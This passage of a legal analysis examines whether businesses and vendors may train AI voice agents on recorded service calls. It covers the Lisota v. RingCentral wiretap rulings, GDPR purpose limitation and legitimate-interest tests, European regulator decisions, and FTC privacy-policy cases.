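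RingCentral's software transcribed calls as they happened, summarised them, picked out key phrases and next steps, and analysed callers' tone for signs of emotion. Heartland used it partly to find calls where a chance to book an appointment was missed. The AI put the patients from those calls in a queue, and an employee typically called them back within 10 minutes.

Lisota said she never knew about or consented to RingCentral's involvement. In July 2025 she sued RingCentral for eavesdropping and Heartland for arranging it. Her first complaint made only a federal claim.

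Judge Lindsay Jenkins first considered whether Lisota had suffered the kind of harm needed to sue in federal court. She compared the complaint with two long-established privacy wrongs, one of which is giving publicity to someone's private life. That wrong requires the information to reach the public or come close to it. She thought RingCentral resembled a company that prints and mails letters for a client. RingCentral might have used the calls to improve its products, but she considered this "an entirely internal use" that did not risk making anything public. That is true only if the finished products do not repeat what callers said.

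The other wrong is intrusion upon seclusion, an offensive intrusion into someone's private affairs, and wiretapping is a standard example. Jenkins found the similarity close enough to let Lisota sue, although the calls were only about appointments. The clothing-shop callers in *Lien v. Talkdesk* failed at this stage. The harm Jenkins recognised was the secret listening, so under her reasoning a caller who accepts being recorded and objects only to later training would have more trouble showing an injury.

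### The January ruling

Lisota still lost in January 2026 because of the ordinary-course exception. Jenkins did not choose between the two readings, since she thought RingCentral satisfied even the narrow one.

Lisota's lawyers argued that dentists and patients can call each other without AI analysis or training. Jenkins answered that RingCentral sold more than the ability to make calls. It advertised an "AI-powered business communications platform" with live transcription, which it could not provide without listening to calls.

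The lawyers also argued that RingCentral used calls to refine its algorithms across "various, distinct, products and services for other customers", which had nothing to do with Lisota's dentist. Jenkins replied that this training was, at minimum, "incidental" to providing the service. This helps the vendor because an activity incidental to the service falls within the exception. Farley and Saladrigas summarise the ruling as finding that the interception was necessary and not incidental, but Jenkins treated either connection as sufficient and relied on "incidental" for the training.

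She relied on RingCentral's own description of why it processes customers' data, which included "improving, and maintaining the Services". She looked in the complaint for plausible allegations that the company also had reasons unrelated to its communication service, and found none.

Lisota relied on earlier cases about advertising. In *Matera v. Google*, a 2016 case about Gmail, a federal court in California found that scanning people's emails to collect data and create targeted advertising was separate from providing email. Google had argued that advertising paid for Gmail. Jenkins thought RingCentral had a better argument than Google's, because training the transcription software improves the phone service directly, while a company can fund a phone service without using the contents of calls.

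### The second complaint

Jenkins allowed Lisota to file a new complaint, which she did on 3 February. According to National Law Review's *When AI Answers the Phone* (2026), the complaint described the AI tools as a separate, optional product and alleged that RingCentral went beyond serving its customers by using patients' calls to train its own models. It also added a claim for intrusion upon seclusion.

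Lisota's lawyers had already raised training in their written arguments the first time, and Jenkins had rejected the point. Some commentators thought the new version of the complaint was stronger. In April a column for BTA, the Business Technology Association, called the training allegation a "potential bombshell" and reported that many analysts expected the complaint to survive.

Jenkins dismissed the case again on 24 July, this time with prejudice, so Lisota could not file another version. Becker's Dental's *Judge dismisses AI lawsuit against Heartland Dental* reports that Jenkins did this because Lisota had already had a chance to fix her complaint. Lisota had argued that the companies' interpretation would "destroy any limiting principle". According to Busch, Jenkins concluded that a limiting principle "plainly exists" and that the facts were "well within" it.

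Neither report explains where Jenkins thought the limit was, how she answered the argument about optional tools, or why the intrusion claim failed. There is no sign of an appeal, and the usual 30 days for filing one ended in August.

### Where the exception might stop

In the January ruling, Jenkins treated listening by AI as part of RingCentral's core service largely because RingCentral advertised it that way. A company that added the same software to an ordinary phone line without mentioning it would have a weaker defence. The advertising helped RingCentral here, whereas callers in the California cases use such advertising as evidence against vendors. A phone company could therefore strengthen its federal defence by describing its product more broadly, though a patient calling her dentist would probably never see the new description.

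Even so, the exception has limits under the January reasoning. Selling recordings to an outside AI developer might help a phone provider pay for its phone service, but that was Google's argument in *Matera*, and Jenkins distinguished it from improving the service itself. A provider that used calls to train an unrelated product, such as software for narrating audiobooks, would also have trouble connecting the training to anything its phone customers receive.

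The argument that the AI tools were optional is not very convincing for transcription. Voicemail can be optional too, but a company that supplies it is still providing phone service. Once a client has switched on live transcription, the software has to process the call's audio to produce the transcript.

Training is different, because RingCentral could presumably have transcribed all of Lisota's calls without training on any of them. The narrow reading requires a link between the need for the interception and providing the service, and it is hard to see why RingCentral needed to train on her calls to serve her dentist. In probably the most doubtful step of the ruling, Jenkins accepted an activity that was "incidental" to the service, which is easier to show than need.

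RingCentral could reply that the Act concerns how a company acquires a call. It could argue that if its software acquired the call once, to transcribe it, and this was not an interception, then adding the transcript to a training set months later does not make it one. This is a good argument when a vendor reuses what the service had to collect anyway, but it would not help much if the vendor made a separate copy of the audio only for training.

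Lisota's other objection was that RingCentral was improving products for other people. A model trained on her call could not have helped with that call, which was already over. But she might benefit the next time she phoned, and earlier callers' data might already have made the transcription of her calls more accurate. For Jenkins, it was enough that training maintained and improved the service, whether or not it benefited the particular call. The Act's reference to the ordinary course of the provider's business gives this view some support.

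An earlier decision about Gmail supports the opposite conclusion. In 2013 a California federal court emphasised an allegation that Google used the contents of emails for its own benefit in services "unrelated to the service of email or the particular user". Lisota's lawyers made almost the same complaint about RingCentral's other products. Jenkins did not apply the Gmail decision because it concerned advertising, but the quoted words could also describe some AI training.

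Suppose a phone provider uses a dentist's calls to teach its transcription software the names of dental procedures. The dentist gets the improved software along with every other client, so the training looks much like maintenance. The provider then uses the same calls to build a voice agent for hotels, which the dentist never buys. Under the broad reading, both uses are probably fine. Under the narrow reading, the hotel agent is much harder to defend, because the dentist's phone service would be the same without it. The provider could answer that a voice agent handles phone calls and so is part of its communications business. Jenkins's January opinion somewhat supports the provider, but it concerned tools that analysed calls between people, and other judges do not have to follow it.

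LexBlog suggests that the ruling could also be a strong defence against claims under state wiretap laws. That seems optimistic for California, where most judges in the recent call cases have considered a vendor a separate listener partly because it could use the calls for its own products. Training on calls can therefore support a caller's claim under CIPA even if it doesn't support one under the federal Act. Farley and Saladrigas expect callers to respond by suing in places where they can also use a state wiretap law.

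### When one party's consent is not enough

The court in Jenkins did not decide whether anyone had consented to RingCentral's listening. The companies' alternative defence was one-party consent, which protects a call participant and anyone they allow to listen.

If Heartland's staff answered, Heartland was a party to the call and could consent to RingCentral's involvement, even though Lisota meant to reach her dentist. If Tru's staff answered, the companies would need to show that Tru had consented. RingCentral argued that Tru had hired Heartland, which had hired RingCentral to supply the services Lisota complained about. Jenkins left the issue open because neither side had properly addressed whether Heartland had authority to consent for Tru.

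None of this depended on what Lisota understood, and her January case did not involve the wording of a recording notice. The ruling therefore gives no guidance on whether "for quality" covers training, or on when a company exceeds a caller's consent.

One-party consent does not protect someone who intercepts a call "for the purpose of committing any criminal or tortious act", a tort being a civil wrong such as invasion of privacy. Plaintiffs use this exception to bring state law into a federal case. In *Chamberlain v. Granola*, the suit over an AI notetaker, federal law would normally accept the consent of the person who used the notetaker in the meeting. Bleicher and Landis report that, according to the complaint, Granola cannot rely on that consent because it was violating CIPA and other laws.

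The main obstacle to this argument is that the crime or tort has to be something other than the interception. Otherwise, federal law would in effect require everyone's consent in states with all-party consent laws. In *Stein v. Edward-Elmhurst Health* (2026), Judge Steven Seeger of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois wrote that there is "no double dipping". A secret recording might violate CIPA, but it is also the interception, so the plaintiff needs a further wrong. Training on the conversation happens later and could qualify if some other law forbids it. A caller might cite CIPA's use clause.

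*Stein* shows how an illegal use of information can matter. Patients alleged that a hospital group's online portal sent their medical information to Facebook in violation of HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law. The hospital group replied that its purpose, marketing, was lawful. Seeger thought this was irrelevant because the statute's words "criminal or tortious" describe the act, not the purpose. He compared it to speeding, where a driver who does 100 miles an hour in a 65 zone can get a ticket without having set out to break the law.

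Under Seeger's interpretation, a vendor that recorded calls to train on them could lose the protection of its client's consent if the training was illegal, even if the vendor only wanted to improve its product. Other courts require an intention to break the law or commit a tort. One of them held that marketing and advertising do not meet that standard, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Tracking Pixel Lawsuit Wave Hits Illinois* (2026). If that view prevails, callers will rarely be able to use the exception against AI vendors, which usually train on calls to improve their software.

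Seeger cited five recent decisions that agreed with him and five that did not, and asked the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, to settle the question. Justia's *Arnold Stein, et al v. Edward-Elmhurst Health* (2026) lists the appeal as filed on 10 April. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues in *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Stein v. Edwards Elmhurst Health Seventh Circuit* that a company must intend to commit a separate crime or tort, and that the patients' interpretation would expose many businesses to large claims over common technology. The privacy group EPIC (2026) supported the patients in a brief it announced that August, arguing that a disclosure that violates HIPAA is enough.

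A win for the patients would not have saved Lisota's wiretap claim. The crime-or-tort exception only removes the defence of one-party consent, and RingCentral won because Jenkins found that it had not intercepted the calls.

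## How European law treats the reuse of recorded calls

In the European Union, a company must justify recording a service call and separately justify training a voice agent on it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers both steps because a recording of an identifiable caller is personal data. Storing, transcribing and copying a recording all count as "processing", and the company needs a lawful reason for each. The GDPR applies whether or not anyone intercepted the call, so the American arguments about tape recorders and telephone equipment are mostly irrelevant.

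Article 6 of the GDPR lists six lawful reasons, or legal bases, for using personal data. A business with a service line can usually consider three of them: the caller's consent, the need to carry out a contract with the caller, and the business's "legitimate interests". The contract basis rarely suits training. An electricity supplier may need to hear what a customer says to correct her bill, but it can correct the bill without training a voice agent on the call.

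The company must also respect purpose limitation. Under Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, it must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and may not later use the data in ways incompatible with them. Funta and Kohlenz (2026) note that a company may change the purpose under narrow conditions. Training on old calls can therefore be unlawful either because the company has no legal basis for it or because training is incompatible with the purpose for which the calls were recorded. Datatilsynet's *Dokumentassistent som støtteværktøj i forsikringssager*, a report by Denmark's data-protection agency on an AI document assistant for insurance cases, discusses the two problems in separate chapters.

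### Why staying on the line is rarely consent

The GDPR defines consent more strictly than American recording laws do. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must express it through a statement or a clear affirmative action. The regulation's preamble adds that silence and inactivity are not enough. Continuing to talk after a notice doesn't clearly show agreement, even if a company could argue that it is an action, because most callers would have kept talking anyway to get done what they phoned about.

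Consent isn't freely given if a caller who refuses has to go without help, which is close to Olsaretti's objection about people who lack an acceptable alternative. Consent also has to be specific. A caller might be happy for a supervisor to review the call but object to a company building a commercial product from it, so a single "yes" to "quality and training" would be a poor basis for both.

The company must be able to prove that each caller consented, and callers must be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. After a caller withdraws, the company can no longer rely on consent to use the recording, though withdrawal doesn't make earlier use unlawful. A developer that retrains its voice agent every month would have to check before each round which callers had withdrawn.

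In April 2019 the Danish data protection agency ruled on an ordinary recording notice. A man had phoned TDC, Denmark's largest telecoms company, and heard that it would record the call for training. According to Fox Rothschild's *Danish DPA*, nobody asked whether he agreed, and when he asked TDC to stop recording, he learned that it could not. Ballard Spahr's *Denmark DPA Rules on How GDPR Applies to Voice Recordings* (2019) reports that TDC gave customers no way to opt in or out.

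TDC argued that it had a legitimate interest in improving its customer service. The Danish data protection agency rejected this argument, according to Clarip's *Consent Required by Danish DPA for Customer Service Call Recording under GDPR*, and told TDC to stop recording calls for training until it had a technical means of collecting consent. Bloomberg Law's *Telecom Voice Recording Ban Is Test Case for EU Privacy Rules* (2019) describes a broader ban, on recording for any purpose, but says an opt-out would also have been enough to lift it. With an opt-out, businesses could record every caller who did not object.

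TDC told callers it was recording them to train staff. If playing a notice was not enough to allow that, a company that trains AI on calls will struggle to rely on the same notice. But TDC gave callers no choice. A business that let people refuse and still get help would have a better case, whichever legal basis it used.

Even in Denmark, organizations can have a legal basis other than consent for recording calls to train staff. The Danish Business Authority, a government agency, states in its notice *Recording of calls to the Customer Center* (2025) that it records calls to improve its service through "continuous training and education of our employees". It relies on the legal basis for public tasks, which a phone company or shop normally can't use. The notice is unusually clear that the training is for employees, so if the authority later wanted to use the recordings to build a voice agent,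 it could hardly claim that callers had known about that use.

Callers who complain may wait years for an answer. In October 2019, a customer objected to Apple's recording of a service call. The Danish Data Protection Agency had to work with authorities in other countries because Apple's main European establishment is in Ireland. The agency's *Final Decision pursuant to Article 60 (8) GDPR* (2024) closed the complaint more than four years later, with no further action.

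### The test for legitimate interests

A company that trains without consent will usually rely on its legitimate interests. This basis has a three-step test: the company must have a legitimate interest, it must need the personal data to pursue that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh its own. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) applied this test to AI in its December 2024 opinion. Ireland's regulator had asked it about both the development and the use of AI models (EDPB, 2025).

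The first step requires the interest to be lawful, clearly described and real, which is fairly easy to meet. Building a voice agent that answers billing questions faster would normally qualify. "Improving our AI" might be too vague, because nobody could judge from it which recordings the company needed.

Necessity is harder to show, particularly for speech recognition. Botnoi, the Thai company that sells telephone agents, greatly improved its recogniser without using customer calls. A European company that wants thousands of customers' calls for the same purpose would have to explain why it couldn't do the same. It would have a stronger argument for using real dialogue, because dialogue is harder to stage. Even then, it might need only the questions and answers with names removed, not the original audio.

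The third step depends heavily on what callers can reasonably expect. A standard notice helps the company only a little, because it mentions the recording but not AI. The company can improve its position by removing personal details, deleting the audio promptly and letting callers object before training starts. Article 21 of the GDPR already gives people a right to object when a company relies on legitimate interests, though the company can sometimes refuse for compelling reasons.

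In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne accepted legitimate interests as a legal basis for AI training when it refused to stop Meta from using public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. Meta had announced its plans and given users a way to object. Callers have a better argument against such training than those users did, because they spoke in a private conversation and may have no account through which to object. A business could answer that it would use far fewer people's data than Meta did, for a much narrower product.

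Selling recordings to an AI developer would be harder to justify. In October 2024 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors. The court accepted that a commercial interest can be legitimate, but pointed out that the association could have asked its members first. A business can also ask its callers first, at least on new calls.

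Legitimate interests are not enough for some kinds of information. Article 9 of the GDPR bars companies from processing health data, or voiceprints that identify people, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. A caller asking an insurer about a late payment may mention cancer treatment. Before training a voice agent on the call, the insurer would have to find and remove such passages, get explicit consent or show that another exception applies.

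### When a new purpose is compatible

Even a company with a legal basis for training must consider whether that use is compatible with the purpose for which it recorded the calls. The EDPB's opinion does not address this question, but Article 6(4) of the GDPR contains the test. According to *Ensuring the lawfulness of the data processing* (2024), guidance on AI from France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, a company must consider the link between the old and new purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the possible consequences for people and whether there are suitable safeguards. Context includes what people could reasonably expect given their relationship with the company.

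The compatibility test applies to purposes that the company did not mention when it collected the data. If a business told callers from the start that it would use recordings to train a voice agent, the purpose has not changed and the test does not apply. The CNIL gives an example very close to vendor training, in which a controller shares data with its processor to improve the processor's algorithm. The controller needs no compatibility test if it planned this and told people when it collected the data. Even with this notice, the company still needs a legal basis for the training.

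The GDPR also presumes that statistical work and scientific research are compatible with the original purpose. The CNIL does not count training a model as statistical work, even though it uses statistical methods, because statistical processing must aim to produce aggregate figures for their own sake. It defines research more broadly, as work that aims to produce new knowledge by scientific methods. A study of how people phrase complaints might qualify, but building a voice agent for sale would be hard to describe that way.

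The compatibility test is probably unavailable if the company recorded the call on the basis of consent. Article 6(4) leaves some doubt, because it can be read as only excusing a company from the test when the new use is based on its own consent or on a law. But according to Cooley's *France issues processor guidelines on reusing personal data to improve or develop*, the CNIL allows the test only where the original purpose was not based on consent. This makes sense because consent has to be specific. If a caller agreed to a recording for coaching, her decision would mean very little if the company could then declare AI training compatible.

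This gives businesses an awkward incentive to rely on legitimate interests instead of asking for consent. A business that asked callers for permission to record for quality monitoring has to ask again before training on the calls, while one that relied on its legitimate interests may be able to reuse its recordings without asking.

Lawyers also disagree about whether a compatible use needs a new legal basis. The GDPR's preamble suggests that it doesn't, because the basis for collecting the data carries over. The CNIL takes the stricter view that the company must always identify a valid basis and inform people, so that they can exercise their rights. A cautious company would identify a basis and inform people, since the preamble isn't binding and the CNIL can fine companies in France.

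### Digi's test database

The main court ruling on compatibility concerns Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider. After a technical fault in April 2018, Digi copied the data of about a third of its customers into a separate database for testing, according to Lexxion. It didn't delete the copy after the testing. In September 2019 an ethical hacker got into the database, which held the details of about 322,000 people, and told Digi. The company fixed the flaw and reported the breach to Hungary's data-protection authority, which fined it about €270,000.

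Digi challenged the fine, and a court in Budapest asked the EU's Court of Justice whether copying the data had breached purpose limitation and whether keeping the copy had breached the rule against storing data for longer than necessary. In *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság*, the Court of Justice held that a company may copy customer data into a new database to run tests and correct errors, as long as this is compatible with the reason it first collected the data. It saw a fairly close connection between the two purposes in Digi's case, because customers had given their details to get internet and television service, and errors in the customer database could disrupt that service.

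Digital Policy Alert's *Ruling in CJEU Case C-77/21 on GDPR purpose and storage limitation regulation* dates the judgment to 20 October 2022 and says it found such databases compatible. That makes the ruling sound broader than it was, because the Court of Justice left the Hungarian judges to apply the Article 6(4) factors. Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action* goes further and suggests that meeting even one factor may be enough. This seems too generous, because a company has to take all of them into account. A close link between two purposes, for example, wouldn't excuse putting medical details at risk.

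*Digi* can help a business that already has a voice agent. If the agent keeps mishearing meter readings and the business uses recordings of the failed calls to correct it, the business is, like Digi, fixing a fault in a service its customers use. Using calls between customers and employees to build a new agent is harder to justify, because there is no fault to fix. The business would have to argue that faster answers are part of the service those customers asked for when they phoned.

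The Court of Justice ruled against Digi on storage, holding that a company may not keep a test database longer than it needs to run the tests and correct the errors. The same reasoning would require a developer to delete its training copy of the recordings when it no longer needs it for training, even if the business can lawfully keep the originals. A vendor would find it very hard to defend keeping an archive for possible use in a future model.

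### Budapest Bank's quality checks

Hungary's data authority has also decided a case about the use of AI on service calls. Budapest Bank used software that searched recordings of customer service calls for keywords and assessed the speakers' emotional state. The bank used the results to monitor call quality, prevent complaints, rate its employees' work and make them more efficient, according to CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI voice*. The bank stored the keywords and emotions with each call, and staff could replay calls in the software for up to 45 days.

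The software ranked the calls, and Technology's Legal Edge reports that the bank used the ranking to decide which customers to phone back. An angry customer might therefore get a call meant to stop her from leaving. The bank had not told customers that it was analysing their calls partly to retain them, so, as Conformally explains, they could not object. The authority also criticised how the bank had assessed its own legitimate interests.

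It fined the bank 250 million forints, or roughly €650,000. CMS lists this as the highest GDPR fine in Hungary.

The Budapest Bank decision weakens Dan Miller's argument that the familiar "for quality" notice already covers the AI on Patagonia's calls. Budapest Bank was also monitoring quality, but it still had to tell customers about the analysis and the bank's other aims. A company that trains a voice agent on calls recorded "for quality" can expect a similar objection.

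The bank analysed its customers' emotions and acted on the results for particular people, which is more intrusive than extracting common questions from redacted transcripts. It was not accused of training a model on the calls. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned most systems that infer employees' emotions at work, so a bank that used such software on its own staff today could violate that law.

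### When the vendor wants the calls

If a vendor acting as a processor uses a business's recordings for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use and has to comply with the rules for controllers. The EDPB (2022) says in its guidelines that the roles depend on what each company actually does, and that a processor that goes beyond its instructions can face penalties. Breaches of the GDPR's basic principles can bring fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

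The European rule resembles the American extension test more than the capability test, since a vendor doesn't become a controller merely because it could train on the calls. Google, which told an American court that it had not trained on callers' data, would probably benefit from this rule in Europe. But a processor that stays within its instructions must still handle personal data lawfully, and the business is responsible for the instructions it gives.

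In January 2022, the CNIL explained how a vendor that processes a client's data can get permission to reuse it. The client must first test whether the vendor's specific intended use is compatible. If the use passes, the client has to authorise it in writing. The client must also inform the people concerned, unless the two companies agree that the vendor will do it. According to datenrecht.ch's *CNIL*, this includes telling them whether they can object. The vendor also needs its own legal basis.

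The client cannot give general permission in advance, which would be a problem for many of the vendors in the American cases. A perpetual licence like the one in Dialpad's terms would not meet the CNIL's requirements if a European client accepted it without assessing a particular use. The usual vendor reply that "our customers opt-in" has the same weakness, because a business can opt in without asking what the vendor plans to build.

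The CNIL gives the example of a cloud provider that wants to use a client's data to improve its cloud services. Pinsent Masons reports that the CNIL thinks this "could be considered compatible", with appropriate safeguards, but that using the data to find sales prospects most likely would not be. One safeguard is to anonymise the data when the provider doesn't need to know who the people are. A vendor could argue that tuning its speech recogniser on recorded calls is much like improving a cloud service. The argument is weaker if the vendor uses the calls to build a voice agent that the client never buys.

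Cooley reports that some vendors expect it to be extremely difficult to get permission from clients under these conditions, because clients would have to do the assessment and would gain little from it. The law firm DAC Beachcroft thinks many vendors would have liked to remain processors while using clients' data to improve their products, which the guidance doesn't allow. IAPP's *CNIL sets parameters for processors reuse of data for product improvement* contrasts the guidance with the more permissive rule for service providers in California's privacy act. A vendor that uses the same terms in both markets could follow the Californian rule and still break the GDPR.

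The GDPR also affects developers that buy recordings. The CNIL says that a company selling data it collected for another purpose must first check that the sale is compatible with the original purpose, and that the buyer must not use a manifestly unlawful dataset. A seller's contractual promise that everyone consented does not prove that they did.

### Calls recorded "for quality"

No European court or regulator appears to have ruled on a case in which a company trained a voice agent on calls it had recorded for quality monitoring, but the factors in Article 6(4) of the GDPR give some idea of what a court or regulator would consider.

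A French energy supplier might record its service calls "for quality", relying on its legitimate interests, and decide two years later to build a voice agent for its own customers. The vendor that stores the recordings might also want to use them to improve an agent it sells to banks and hotels. Both projects would need a compatibility test because the supplier didn't mention AI to callers.

Training an agent is more closely linked to quality checks in the supplier's project than in the vendor's. Checking how employees answer questions about bills and teaching a machine to answer the same questions both serve people who phone the supplier. Quality checks exist to help employees do their jobs, while the agent may replace them. But purpose limitation protects the caller's data, not the employee's job, so this difference matters mainly if callers chose what to say because they expected a human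 audience. The vendor's project has little connection with the quality of the supplier's service. At most, the supplier might get a slightly better product later.

The two projects also differ in context. Someone who phones an energy company knows that it will keep the recording and probably expects it to learn from complaints. She has no relationship with the vendor, may never have heard of it, and would be surprised that her argument about a bill had helped train the AI agent on a hotel's booking line.

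Both projects use the same recordings, so the content is equally sensitive. Energy customers talk about unpaid bills, and sometimes about illness, because some depend on electricity for medical equipment. But the supplier already has this information, while the vendor would keep it for its own purpose and perhaps combine it with calls from other clients. If the vendor kept the audio, it might be able to recognise the same person when she phones her bank.

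The consequences depend on how each company builds its agent. A model that only sorts calls by subject is unlikely to harm anyone. If a model repeats information from the calls it was trained on, the supplier's agent could reveal one customer's details to another, and the vendor's could reveal them to people who phone a different company. Whether a trained model still contains personal data is a separate and difficult question.

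The supplier would have a fairly good case for its project if it used only redacted transcripts, excluded calls about health, let customers object before training and deleted the training set afterwards. The same safeguards would help the vendor, but an energy customer's complaint would still have no link to a hotel booking. The vendor would have a better case if it asked only to use a sample of redacted calls to improve the speech recogniser that the supplier already uses. That would be close to the CNIL's cloud example, even if other clients also benefited.

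So the supplier could probably train its own agent if it took enough care, but the vendor probably could not train its general product without first changing what callers are told. If the supplier had relied on consent to record the calls, it would need new consent to train either agent. If it had told callers about both projects from the start, neither would need a compatibility test, though the vendor's would still have to pass the balancing part of the legitimate-interests test.

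This approach depends less on the wording of the notice than the American rules do, and more on how the company behaves. A supplier can still train lawfully on calls recorded under a vague notice if it has good safeguards, but even a detailed notice may not be enough if the supplier collects far more than it needs. Callers have less certainty because they can't tell from the notice alone whether training is lawful.

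### Germany and the United Kingdom

Germany also makes it a crime to record another person's privately spoken words without authority. Section 201 of its Criminal Code sets a penalty of up to three years in prison or a fine, and it also covers anyone who uses such a recording or gives a third party access to it. A business that records German callers therefore needs their agreement, or some other authority, before recording starts. Legitimate interests under the GDPR may not protect it from prosecution.

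On the most natural reading, the ban on use covers only recordings made without authority, so a business that recorded calls with permission would not commit this offence by later training on its recordings, though it would still have to comply with the GDPR. If the business never had permission, a vendor that knowingly trained on the recordings could itself be committing a crime, much as it could under the American Wiretap Act's ban on using intercepted calls.

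A German business that asks callers for permission to record so that it avoids prosecution may also have chosen consent as its legal basis under the GDPR. It would then probably have to ask callers again before training AI on their calls. It might argue that the two kinds of permission are separate and that it relied on legitimate interests under the GDPR, but callers who agreed to recording for quality could fairly complain that they were never told the difference.

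The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended it, setting out the compatibility test in a new article with factors similar to the EU's. The new article is clearer than the EU's text on consent. A company that relied on consent to collect data generally needs new consent to use it for a new purpose, with narrow exceptions. A British business that asked callers to agree to recording for quality purposes would therefore have great difficulty training an AI voice agent on those calls without asking again.

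The Act also makes clear that scientific research can be commercial. Voice-agent developers may want to describe their work as research, because reuse for research more easily counts as compatible with the original purpose. But the work must reasonably be called scientific, and it is doubtful that tuning an agent to sound friendlier on the phone qualifies. The CNIL's guidance on vendors does not bind British companies, though DAC Beachcroft expected the UK regulator to consider it when forming its own view.

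### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR to make AI training easier to justify. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws, would add an Article 88c stating that a company may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. The company would still have to weigh those interests against people's rights, limit the data it uses and give people an unconditional right to object. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the proposal before it becomes law.

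The proposed Article 88c would leave much of the current law on recorded calls in place. The EDPB already accepts that a developer can rely on legitimate interests, and the article would keep the balancing test. Its unconditional right to object would improve callers' position, since a company can currently refuse some objections. To honour an objection, a company would have to find every recording of that caller, which is difficult if the vendor has already removed names and account numbers.

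The proposed changes on research could matter more. The Commission would define scientific research to include work that supports innovation and serves a commercial interest, and would confirm that a company doing such research need not apply the Article 6(4) factors. A vendor could then argue that developing a new voice agent is research, and that the difference between an energy customer's complaint and a hotel's booking line no longer matters. Regulators would probably resist this interpretation because it would cover almost any product development, but the vendor would have a better argument than under present law.

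Under another proposed change, a developer that did not set out to collect sensitive information would have to try to keep it out of the training data and remove any it found. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer could leave the information in but would have to stop the model from revealing it. This would suit a company whose customers unexpectedly mention illnesses while asking about their bills, but it would suit a clinic's service line much less, since people phone a clinic mainly to discuss their health.

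## Whether a new notice or privacy policy can cover old recordings

A company that recorded calls in 2022 and decides in 2026 to train a voice agent on them cannot change the notice its callers heard, but it can rewrite its privacy policy, write to its customers or ask them for permission. Few American recording laws restrict how a business later uses a call it recorded lawfully, so they give the company little reason to take any of these steps. Consumer-protection law and California's privacy rules set stricter limits.

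### Gateway Learning's new policy

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the US ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Its first case about a changed privacy policy, in 2004, concerned Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading products. Gateway had promised not to sell, rent or loan customers' personal information without their explicit consent. The FTC alleged that Gateway began renting this information to marketers in April 2003, including phone numbers and the age ranges of customers' children. In June, Gateway rewrote the policy to allow this and kept renting out information collected before the change, without contacting existing customers.

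The FTC charged that Gateway deceived customers by breaking its promises not to share their information and to tell them about changes. It also charged that applying the new policy to old information was unfair. "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played," said Howard Beales, who ran the agency's consumer-protection bureau.

Gateway settled without admitting a violation and gave up the $4,608 it had earned. Under the FTC's final order (2004), Gateway could not share information it had collected before 20 June 2003 unless the customer opted in. The order was stricter than Gateway's original policy, quoted in the FTC's complaint (2004), which promised only to announce changes on the site or by email and let customers opt out.

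In February 2024, FTC staff applied the same reasoning to AI, warning that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it starts using customers' data for AI training and tells them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms or privacy policy. The staff cited Gateway and a 2023 case against a genetic-testing company that had expanded the types of third parties that could receive data it already held.

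This is a serious warning to anyone with an archive of calls, but it doesn't settle whether a new notice can cover old recordings. Gateway's settlement binds only Gateway, and a staff blog post is not a regulation. The post is about quiet changes, so a company that announced its plans prominently could argue that its case is different. Callers cannot sue under the FTC Act themselves, so they would have to wait for the agency to enforce it.

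Banks have a further argument based on the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial-privacy law, which generally lets them share customers' information unless the customers opt out. After Visa asked about the Gateway order, the FTC (2004) replied that the order did not interpret or alter the Act.

For recorded calls, the main difficulty is identifying a promise that the company broke. Gateway had said it would never do what it later did, and the FTC (2004) stressed this contradiction in explaining the case. A shop that announces "this call may be recorded for quality" has not promised to avoid every other use. The FTC also alleged that Gateway's customers suffered a concrete injury, including unwanted direct mail. A caller whose question about opening hours is added to a training set would have trouble showing a comparable injury, unless the trained agent revealed something about her.

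A more recent FTC case did involve an AI developer, but no change in terms. In March 2026 the FTC announced a settlement with the dating app OkCupid, which it accused of giving an outside company access to nearly three million users' photos without restricting their use. Inside Privacy's *FTC Alleges OkCupid Data Sharing Amounted to a Deceptive Practice* identifies the recipient as Clarifai, a facial-recognition AI developer that OkCupid's founders had invested in.

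OkCupid's policy listed the kinds of company that might receive users' data, and the FTC alleged that Clarifai did not fit any of them. The settlement forbids OkCupid from misrepresenting why it collects, uses or discloses data. It included no financial penalty, and the FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. A business that gave its recordings to a voice-agent developer could face the same charge if its policy limited data sharing to other kinds of company.

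### Policies that callers never saw

Many companies would say they have nothing to change because their privacy policies have mentioned "improving our services" for years. If a shop's 2022 policy contained those words, its lawyers can argue that training a voice agent in 2026 is a use the shop had already disclosed. The argument is reasonable if the agent answers that shop's phone. It is weaker if the agent is a vendor's product, since customers would take "our services" to mean the shop's services.

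Someone who phones a business may never have seen its website. The closest ruling is *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007). Douglas bought phone service from AOL, which sold that business to Talk America. Goldman reports in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Contract Amendment Without Notice* that Talk America posted revised terms on its website, including a clause that sent disputes to private arbitration, and that Douglas had no reason to go back and read them.

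The Ninth Circuit held that the customer was not bound by the changed terms. According to Stanford CIS (2007), the judges thought customers would otherwise have to visit the site every day and compare every word with the old contract. The case was about contract terms, not privacy or recording. Still, if a paying telephone customer doesn't have to check for changed terms, someone who called a shop once probably shouldn't have to either.

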